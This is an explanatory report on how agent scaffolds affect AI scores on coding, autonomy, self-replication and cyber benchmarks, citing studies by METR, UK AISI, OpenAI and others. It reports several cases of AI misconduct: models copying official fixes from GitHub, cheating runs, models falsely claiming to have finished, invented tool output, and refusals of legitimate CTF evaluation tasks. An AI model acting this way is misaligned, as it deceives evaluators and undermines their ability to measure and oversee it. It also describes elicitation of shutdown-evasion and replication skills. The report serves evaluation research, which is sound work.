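On this benchmark, mini-SWE-agent's simple loop also beat the developers' own products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in the agent from Factory, another vendor. The Anthropic and OpenAI products did less work per issue. GPT 5.5 cost $0.65 and took under two minutes in Codex, compared with $1.36 and seven minutes in mini-SWE-agent, and the two Opus runs differed even more. Companies may build their products to answer quickly and cheaply, and longer runs might have closed the gap. But Factory's agent took nearly as long as mini-SWE-agent and cost almost as much, so differences in time and cost can't fully explain the lower scores.

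The difference in GPT 5.5's scores between scaffolds came almost entirely from short tasks. On the 42 issues that would take an engineer one to four hours, the model scored 50% in both mini-SWE-agent and Codex, and 48% in Factory's agent.

### What a score of 97% can no longer show

SWE-bench Verified has too many faulty tests for a score of 97% to be a plain measure of skill. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and the audit found serious defects in 59.4% of the issues. Some tests require one particular implementation. In one case, they import a function by a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check behaviour the issue did not specify.

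That share amounts to 82 defective issues, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Opus 5 failed only 15 issues, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the issues were defective, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. SWE-bench's creators put saturation between 87% and 95%, according to Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast. Opus 5's score of 97% is above all these estimates.

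Models could pass defective tests if they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract benchmark material from three other models, with up to 15 turns for each issue. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option that the project added in a later release. The hidden tests required that option, but the issue did not explicitly ask for it. The reviewers may also have been too strict, and a strong model may be able to guess what some of the tests require from the style of the surrounding code. It is hard to tell from a score alone whether a model remembered the answer or guessed well.

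Either way, the narrow gap between scaffolds on this benchmark is weak evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering. If a model has memorized a fix, a scaffold that helps it find the right file adds little. Differences between scaffolds also shrink as scores approach 100%. The 29-point gap that Pimpale and colleagues found multiplied the odds of success by about 3.3, but the same improvement in odds would add less than seven points to a score of 90%.

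A high score may not mean good code, either. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the twelve projects review model-written patches for 95 of the issues. They would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests. A scaffold tuned to pass more tests could therefore raise the score without producing more patches that maintainers would merge.

### The gap on harder benchmarks

OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages, often with solutions that span several files. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tested models on it in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal. To check its set-up, it also ran three OpenAI models in Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these scores:

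| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

Codex raised the largest GPT model's score by about 4 points and the smallest one's by almost 15. The smallest model in Codex matched the largest in Terminus-2. CAIS reports a 25% gap for the older GPT-5. The Claude models did at least as well in the bare terminal as in Anthropic's own tests. Codex may help the GPT models because OpenAI trained them to work with its tools, and it may help the smaller ones more because they adapt less well to other tools. But GPT 5.5 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex, so Codex's advantage does not hold for every model and benchmark.

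Other results for the same benchmark vary by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. CAIS's 51.4% in a bare terminal is between the two. On Terminal-Bench 2, they cite an automated search for better scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Changes to another agent's prompts, control software and checks raised its score from 52.8% to 66.5%. Published examples probably overstate the typical gain, because developers have little reason to write about changes that had no effect.

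Internet access can change a score as much as a new scaffold. Like Epoch AI, CAIS tried to stop agents from looking up the real fix on GitHub or in the project's saved history. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that one leading model had copied the official solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes remained once they blocked GitHub. The other 114 amount to almost 16% of the benchmark, more than Codex added for any of the three models in the table. When scaffolds are compared under different network rules, a higher score could therefore come from copying rather than better engineering.

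Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and released a new version with 642. They also found that, for open-weight models, the choice of scaffold changed cost more than accuracy. But the new version left little accuracy to gain: Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 resolves 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent. On a harder subset, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. That subset has only 51 tasks, so a score of 85% has a standard error of five points, and a comparison could easily miss a scaffold effect of the size now common in coding.

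## Scaffolds in autonomy and self-replication tests

METR measures most of its time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In February 2026 it ran two models in Claude Code and Codex instead and found no measurable gain. Some readers distrust METR's results because most don't come from these products, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much engineering into. In other experiments, mostly on older models, a modest change to the scaffold's loop nearly doubled one model's score and cut another's by almost a quarter.

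### ReAct and Triframe

METR's ReAct scaffold is the plain loop described earlier. Until METR changed its testing software, it used a very similar scaffold called Modular, which gave the model Python and shell commands as tools. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models in Modular when they introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Triframe puts more work into each action. The model writes a plan and then proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that the options vary. It gives each command two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average. METR describes the current version as a team of subagents in which an adviser suggests strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals.

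CodeMonkeys and Anthropic's high-scoring coding runs chose among finished patches, while Triframe chooses among candidates for each single step before running any of them. This should help when a wrong command can't be undone, but the raters must judge each command without seeing its output, and the agent writes six commands for every one it runs.

METR built Triframe for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in the simpler loop. It now considers Triframe suited to reasoning models in general. Triframe's control flow is elaborate, but METR tuned it to a type of model, not to the test. Kwa and colleagues developed their scaffolds on a separate set of tasks and used no task-specific prompts, apart from a simpler prompting scaffold for the shortest tasks.

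Kwa and colleagues spent most of their effort on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about two to three engineer-weeks of iterative work on each. They ran the other models in the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. They therefore called their results "a reasonable lower bound". They had found that good elicitation can make a very large difference, and cited METR's work on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, as one example.

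METR has also used its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in the real world. In its report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR observed that agents that solve hour-long programming tasks can still fail badly at stocking a vending machine or organising a party. The two descriptions are compatible, because a better scaffold might raise a model's score on METR's tasks and the same agent might still do worse in messier settings.

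METR now chooses a scaffold for each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small development set, pick a scaffold from a list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. It involves less tuning than a vendor might do for a coding benchmark, but more than running every model in an unmodified generic loop.

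### How task results become a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, the model picks the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the longer tasks and timed its own staff on the shortest ones. A task's length *t* is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Where METR had no usable timings, it estimated the length.

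Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The fit gives two numbers for each agent, *h* and β. When a task's length equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is σ(0) = 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's results on similar tasks tend to be correlated, so each task in a family of *n* tasks has weight 1/√n to keep large families from dominating the result.

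The formula can also convert a scaffold's effect on success rates into an effect on the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Since σ(x) = 0.8 when x = ln 4, its slope is β = ln 4 / ln(162/30) ≈ 0.82. If a better scaffold doubled this model's horizon without changing the slope, its success rate on 162-minute tasks would rise from 50% to σ(0.82 × ln 2), or about 64%. Conversely, a rise from 50% to 60% on those tasks would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.5^(1/0.82), or about 1.6. A ten-point scaffold effect, near the upper end of what now separates two competent coding scaffolds, would therefore look much larger when expressed as a time horizon.

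Horizons are also imprecise. METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, roughly a factor of two on either side of the central estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so it partly cancels when two agents are compared on the same tasks.

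### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

By early 2026, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. For the February experiment, a METR researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR describes Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and these prompts include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each optimised their product for their own models.

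The researcher changed the products only slightly, adding automatic retries for requests that timed out and messages telling the agents how many tokens they had left. To look for technical faults, the researcher read transcripts from tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. A language model also searched all the runs for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the runs it flagged.

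Claude Code had the longer horizon for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. For GPT-5, Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5% of samples and METR's scaffold, Triframe, had it in the other 85.5%. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, but neither result is close to significant by the usual standard, which requires one scaffold to be ahead in at least 97.5% of samples.

A product such as Claude Code might need more tokens than a plain loop, since subagents and long prompts use them up. METR had given Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 sixteen million, regardless of scaffold. To check whether this was enough, the researcher plotted the score each agent would have had with smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR repeated the measurement for that pairing with 32 million tokens, and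 the preliminary horizon barely changed.

The transcripts show failures that may explain why the products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, for example offering to commit the changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them on a script that didn't print the results. These are selected examples, and METR did not count how often each failure occurred. But they fit its broader explanation that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, while agents in a time-horizon test work alone.

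### How much weight the null result can bear

The 50.7% figure means the two scaffolds performed about equally, but it doesn't show how large a difference the experiment could have missed, because bootstrap differences of a few minutes or of several hours could produce the same percentage. In January 2026, METR had estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The comparison between scaffolds is more precise than that interval suggests because both agents attempted the same tasks, but it could still have missed a moderate gain.

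METR's choice of baselines may also have favoured its own scaffolds a little. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. This is a fair test of METR's current practice of choosing a scaffold for each model, but it is less informative about an evaluator who uses one fixed loop for everything.

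METR tested the general GPT-5 model rather than OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex. The researcher doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. But doubling GPT-5's horizon would raise the success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to about 64%, a larger effect than most recent coding comparisons have found. An effect that METR considers too small to change its conclusions could therefore still be large on a coding leaderboard.

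An earlier result makes a big hidden gain from a Codex model less likely. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with two hours and 42 minutes in its own scaffold. A simpler scaffold with autocompaction, which condenses the context as it fills up, also seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, though by a smaller margin. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex around somewhat different workflows, and noted that the autocompaction scaffold had received much less development. METR did not run the three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the threefold gap is only a rough estimate. A gap that large may also partly reflect faults in how METR connected Codex to its tests.

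METR says its versions of both products were still rough in February. It thought that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, could improve them moderately. It had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and seen no major improvement. Together, these tests are fairly good evidence that an evaluator can't expect a large gain from putting a model into its developer's coding product. They are weaker evidence about scaffolds in general, because someone who wanted a dangerous agent could build a scaffold for that purpose.

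### A change of testing software

METR ran another scaffold comparison partly by accident. In January 2026 it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. The move also changed the scaffolds and their prompts. To see whether it affected the results, METR compared five models on the original tasks:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Change |
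|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

METR also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third. On the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, o3 no longer had an advantage in Vivaria, with a horizon of 116 minutes there and 119 in Inspect.

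Scoring decisions can change a time horizon by similar amounts. METR found 14 runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated, and counting them as failures lowered the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised the main estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. If a scaffold lengthened the horizon by less than about a third, its effect would therefore be hard to distinguish from the effects of noise, faulty tasks and decisions about what counts as cheating.

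### Older experiments with larger effects

METR (2024) had earlier tried to measure how much more capability people could get from an existing model. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including building a small web server, repairing broken servers and answering difficult science questions. It tested successive versions of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold, then kept the latest version fixed while it improved the scaffold.

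The basic scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, for Bash and Python. METR first switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. In the final version, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a copy of GPT-4 that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions chose the best one. This last change therefore involved fine-tuning as well as scaffolding.

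OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to about 30%. METR's later improvements together added another eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise performance dramatically once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent.

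Scaffold changes lowered performance more easily than they raised it. METR also ran GPT-4 in two public agents, a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library and a modified release of AutoGPT. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent had done very poorly until METR gave it tools that shortened long outputs and stopped commands that ran for too long. In coding tests too, a scaffold that suits a model badly can lower performance far more than careful tuning of a good scaffold raises it.

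*PaperBench* (2025) gives a clearer example of large gains from changing the agent's loop. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, so it tests whether models could do AI research on their own. The standard scaffold, BasicAgent, was a simple loop with a shell, Python, a web browser and a tool for reading long documents. Agents had up to 12 hours per paper. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve.

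The team then built IterativeAgent, which stopped the model from ending the run early, and wrote new prompts instructing it to work in small pieces. The table gives the average share of each paper's weighted requirements that the agents met.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 points |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 points |

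Claude led o1 by almost eight points with BasicAgent but trailed it by more than eight with IterativeAgent. The standard errors were all below one point, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. An evaluator who used only BasicAgent would have missed almost half of what o1 could do, and one who used only IterativeAgent would have underestimated Claude.

The new loop doesn't let the model stop early, which corrected a weakness that METR had also seen. Kwa and colleagues attributed half of o1's failed runs (16 of 32) to giving up too soon, compared with 8 of 31 for an early version of GPT-4. Extra time alone did little for o1, whose *PaperBench* score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0% when the limit went from 12 to 36 hours.

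Claude was less prone to this weakness, so it had less to gain from being prevented from stopping early. The team suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and thought Claude might have beaten o1 again if BasicAgent had kept its old prompts and only prevented early stopping. *PaperBench* did not test that version, so the separate effects of the prompts and the stopping rule remain unknown.

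These gains don't contradict METR's results from February 2026. Newer models may need less help to keep working, and METR had looked for spurious failures before its main runs. BasicAgent was a first baseline, and *PaperBench* predicted that better scaffolds would raise the scores. The largest gains came from removing an obvious obstacle, which is the kind of problem METR's development set is meant to expose.

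### Newer models and the choice between the two designs

Starace's GAIA study provides some evidence on 2026 models, although GAIA tests general assistance, not autonomy in METR's sense. He first called his scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater "triframe-style". He renamed it because in METR's triframe scaffold a single model plans and votes on each action, while his scaffold assigns whole subtasks and reviews progress on them.

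On GAIA's harder level, Starace found that this scaffold beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In METR's preliminary results, by contrast, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The two studies used different models, tasks and scaffolds, and Starace turned reasoning off and used different tools in ReAct. Even so, the conflicting results are a reason to be wary of a simple rule that Claude and OpenAI models need different scaffold designs.

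The structured scaffolds in Starace's study made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered from mistakes more often at the harder level. Recovery should matter more in longer tasks, which offer more chances for mistakes, but his tasks are too short to test this properly. The advantage also did not extend to every kind of task. He had predicted that writing a plan first would help with tasks that involve reading files, but his data did not support this.

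METR's suite is of limited use for testing scaffolds on the strongest current models. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable, a warning it added when publishing its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It also lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models for which it has no published horizon, so it has no results to compare with Starace's largest and smallest scaffold gaps. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. If a model already completes nearly all the shorter tasks, an experiment has to detect a scaffold's effect from a few long tasks, and the lengths of most of those are estimates.

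Even among tasks near the horizon, a scaffold could help more on some than on others. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scaffold that only made the model more consistent would raise scores most on the mixed third. To raise scores on the tasks it always failed, a scaffold would have to supply something the model lacked, such as a tool or a better way to keep track of its work.

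### Self-replication

UK AISI reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests are simplified, and the institute has found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Models also improved on other autonomy tests. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

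It is harder to say how much a better scaffold would have added to the 60%. UK AISI compared a simple ReAct loop with the best outside scaffolds on SWE-bench, where coding companies had spent months improving their agents. Replication tasks have no comparable public contest, so there are fewer specialised scaffolds to borrow. A scaffold built for tasks like those in RepliBench might track passwords and accounts across machines, or check that each new copy was running before moving on.

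Small improvements could also compound when an agent has to complete every step in sequence. Suppose replication takes ten independent steps, and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time and can't retry. It would then replicate about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A scaffold that raised each step to 95% would increase this to about 60%, a gain of 25 points, while a test made of separate component tasks would show a gain of only five. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which would raise both totals and probably narrow the gap between them.

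METR assesses the risk that a model could replicate and evade shutdown largely from the model's time horizon, which mostly reflects performance on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's comparisons of Claude Code and Codex are therefore only indirect evidence about replication. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but did not verify this independently.

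METR's 2024 study came closer to testing replication skills. In four of its 195 tasks, the agent had to keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. These tasks made up only 5% of the total score, so we can't infer much about them from the eight-point gain from better scaffolding. METR warned that its estimate might be too low for dangerous capabilities, because these capabilities may be further from the tasks OpenAI had already trained the model to do well and so leave more room for easy improvements.

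## Scaffolds in cyber capability tests

UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its cyber tests and raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. This gain was over its previous best scaffold, which fits METR's warning that dangerous capabilities may leave more room for easy improvements. Other cyber results range from no measurable effect, in a joint test by nine public bodies, to vendors' claims of doubled performance. Most of the large claims come from comparisons that also changed the model or the number of attempts.

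### The usual test agent

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions and built an agent of the usual kind to attempt them. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment, running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. At step *t* the model reads its memory mₜ and writes a response rₜ containing one command aₜ. The scaffold runs the command, which takes the environment from state sₜ₋₁ to state sₜ and produces an output oₜ. It then updates the memory for the next step:

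rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

This scaffold is a ReAct loop whose memory holds only the first prompt and the last three responses and outputs. To compensate, the model has to include a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log of earlier actions in every response. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches 15 steps.

Better cyber agents mostly differ from this one in three respects, starting with how they handle commands. A plain scaffold runs a command, waits for it to finish and returns the output, which doesn't suit security programs that stay open and need further input. *EnIGMA*, a 2025 conference paper, describes an agent with tools for such programs and reports substantially better results on three CTF benchmarks. It also reports that models sometimes "soliloquize", meaning they invent a command's output instead of waiting for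 it. A scaffold can guard against this by cutting off the model's reply after the first command.

Prompts can supply knowledge of the field, but they also affect whether a model cooperates. In early trials for Cybench, some models refused tasks on ethical grounds, so the team told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system's vulnerabilities as part of a challenge. After that, only two Claude models refused, and they did so rarely. Without such a line, an evaluator could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

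On long tasks, the scaffold also has to manage the whole attempt, including what stays in memory, when to abandon an approach and which jobs to give to helper agents. A cyber range with dozens of steps needs much more of this management than a 15-step CTF run.

### Low scores on early CTF benchmarks

Cybench ran the two models that had performed best in four scaffolds to test how much the scaffold affected results. The first was the standard agent. The second dropped the written reflection and planning, so the model produced only commands. The third gave the model a terminal that kept its state between commands, and the fourth added web search. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

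| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Commands only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Persistent terminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

Each task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's best and worst results differ by two tasks and GPT-4o's by three. Zhang, Perry and colleagues concluded that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, and suggested that freer tools also make an agent's job more complicated. This resembles the reversal between o1 and Claude in *PaperBench*, but the evidence is much weaker. A stronger hint comes from runs in which the agents answered intermediate questions on the way to the flag. In those runs, the persistent terminal raised Claude's score from 17.5% to 27.5%, while GPT-4o's fell from 22.5% to 20.0%.

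Allowing GPT-4o three attempts instead of one in the standard scaffold raised the share of tasks it solved from 12.5% to 17.5%, a bigger change than most of the alternative scaffolds made. Without the intermediate questions, neither model in any of the four scaffolds solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

Results on InterCode-CTF, an easier, high-school-level benchmark, changed far more. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues reported a score of 29%, and Abramovich and colleagues reached 72%. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95%. Its agent used a prompt that combined ReAct with planning, had ordinary Linux tools and Python packages, and made several attempts where needed. Palisade Research, which released the agent, says the agent completed most challenges in one or two turns.

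This result is evidence that 29% was not the limit of what models of that period could do. It doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold, because the three groups used their own agents and did not hold the model and the number of attempts fixed. But a model that finishes in two turns hardly needs a sophisticated scaffold to manage a long attempt. The weaker agents may have lacked something more basic, such as a useful package or a clear prompt. If so, many of their failures were spurious in METR's sense.

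### UK AISI's two-week experiment

UK AISI compared two scaffolds around the same unnamed leading model. The baseline was the institute's previous best cyber scaffold. To build the other, staff ran two weeks of elicitation experiments on a development set of tasks. Based on the results, they reworked the tool for running shell commands, added cyber knowledge to the system prompts (for example from CAPEC, a public catalogue of common attack patterns), and altered the agent's architecture to improve its behaviour over longer tasks.

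The institute ran the new agent 15 times and the old one 10 times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. It used these runs to estimate pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the five extra runs made the estimate for the new agent more precise but did not give the agent more chances to find a flag. The new agent scored nearly ten points higher.

The new scaffold also reached a success rate of about 25% with only around 13% of the tokens that the old one needed. If the old scaffold had used its entire budget of 2.5 million tokens to reach that rate, the new one would have needed about 325,000. The measured benefit of a scaffold therefore depends partly on the token budget at which an evaluator compares the two.

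The institute's account is unclear about whether staff tuned the agent on the same tasks they used to measure the ten-point gain. The main text describes the gain as an improvement on the development set, but the chart's caption describes that set as separate from the tasks in the comparison. If the tasks were the same, some of the gain may not carry over to new ones, so the result is much stronger evidence of a general improvement if the caption is right.

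On either reading, the experiment is also limited to one model, and because the three changes were made together, the result doesn't show which of them helped. The repeats reduce the effect of luck within each task, but they don't show whether another set of cyber tasks would give the same gain. The institute doesn't publish the number of tasks or the exact scores.

The choice of baseline, however, probably makes the gain look smaller than an evaluator starting from a bare loop would find. The baseline was UK AISI's previous best scaffold, and the institute had presumably already fixed its obvious faults. The text does call that scaffold "non-optimised" when discussing token use, which suggests that it had received less work than its successor.

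A ten-point gain in the middle of the scale multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 to 1.6. Pimpale and colleagues found a 29-point gap between a simple coding scaffold and the best public one, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 3.3. Two weeks is also short compared with the months that coding companies put into their agents.

Progress in models had a larger effect over the same period. The best models' success rate on the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025, or about two points a month. At that rate, models would take roughly five months to gain ten points. The ten-point figure and the monthly rate come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

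### Small changes with no clear effect

A joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested much smaller changes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group led by UK AISI ran two anonymised models, E and F, on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. The agents had tools for shell commands, Python and text editing.

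The group tried two alternatives to its standard prompt. One told the model to reason in steps, and the other also gave it a worked example. Neither helped:

| Model and benchmark | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, InterCode-CTF | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F, InterCode-CTF | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

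In a statistical model that combined all the experiments, neither the prompt change nor the removal of a single tool had a significant effect. Agents without the Python tool ran Python from the shell, and agents without the shell tools ran shell commands from Python. The prompts still mentioned the missing tools, so the agents sometimes wasted calls on them.

When the Python tool was removed on InterCode-CTF, the workarounds increased token use 13-fold for model E and 120-fold for model F. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend more disruptive tests, such as removing Python itself from the container.

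These results are compatible with UK AISI's ten-point gain. The joint exercise added generic advice about reasoning, which a competent model may already follow, and removed tools that the agent could replace. UK AISI instead added domain knowledge and redesigned the command tool and the control of long attempts. The Cybench half of the joint exercise also provided little evidence, because both models failed about nine in ten tasks whatever the prompt.

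The transcripts still show errors that a better scaffold could prevent. Agents confused file paths, as Anthropic's models had in coding tasks. They also tried to run Python scripts as shell commands and called tools by the wrong names. Model E's Python outputs were too long for the tool to display in 7.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% for model F.

### Five scaffolds around one model

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) tested which scaffold is best for cyber work by running alias2-mini, a model of middling strength, on 33 Cybench tasks in five scaffolds. Each scaffold had one run per task and the same time limits. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe are general coding agents. CAI and GCAI are cyber agents from Alias Robotics, which also makes alias2-mini.

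| Scaffold | Purpose | Tasks solved (of 33) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | coding | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | coding | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | coding | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | cyber | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | cyber | 7 | $727 |

The two best scaffolds were general coding products, and neither cyber agent beat any of the coding agents. CAI's low score is weak evidence about its design, since it stopped at $10 or 100 turns per run and the others had no such tight cap. A language model had repeatedly rewritten GCAI's code, keeping each change that improved its score on a set of Cybench training tasks. GCAI still solved five fewer tasks than Claude Code and none that Claude Code missed. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive, since there were only 33 tasks with one run on each.

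Codex matched Claude Code's score at a third of the cost, and both solved 14 of the same tasks. Scaffolds with the same score can differ a great deal in cost on cyber tasks, as in the coding comparisons by Vats and Golev.

Four of the scaffolds, all but Vibe, together solved 17 tasks, two more than the best single scaffold. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that scaffolds complement one another and that the best choice is a combination. But combining four scaffolds also gives the model four attempts at every task. If a task has the same 20% chance of success in each scaffold, at least one of the four runs will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Exactly one will succeed with probability 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, or 41%, and it will then look as if only that scaffold can solve the task. The study found three tasks that only one scaffold solved, about as many as luck would produce among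 seven tasks with a 20% chance of success.

A fair test would compare the four scaffolds' combined result against four runs of a single scaffold. The closest comparison is an earlier trial, run under different limits, in which alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 tasks with three attempts at each. The four scaffolds together solved 17.

A second experiment also points to luck. The team ran the four scaffolds at the same time on separate copies of each task, with no communication between them, and stopped when any of them found the flag. Together the scaffolds again solved 17 tasks, but this time they solved one that all four had failed before and missed one that Codex had solved.

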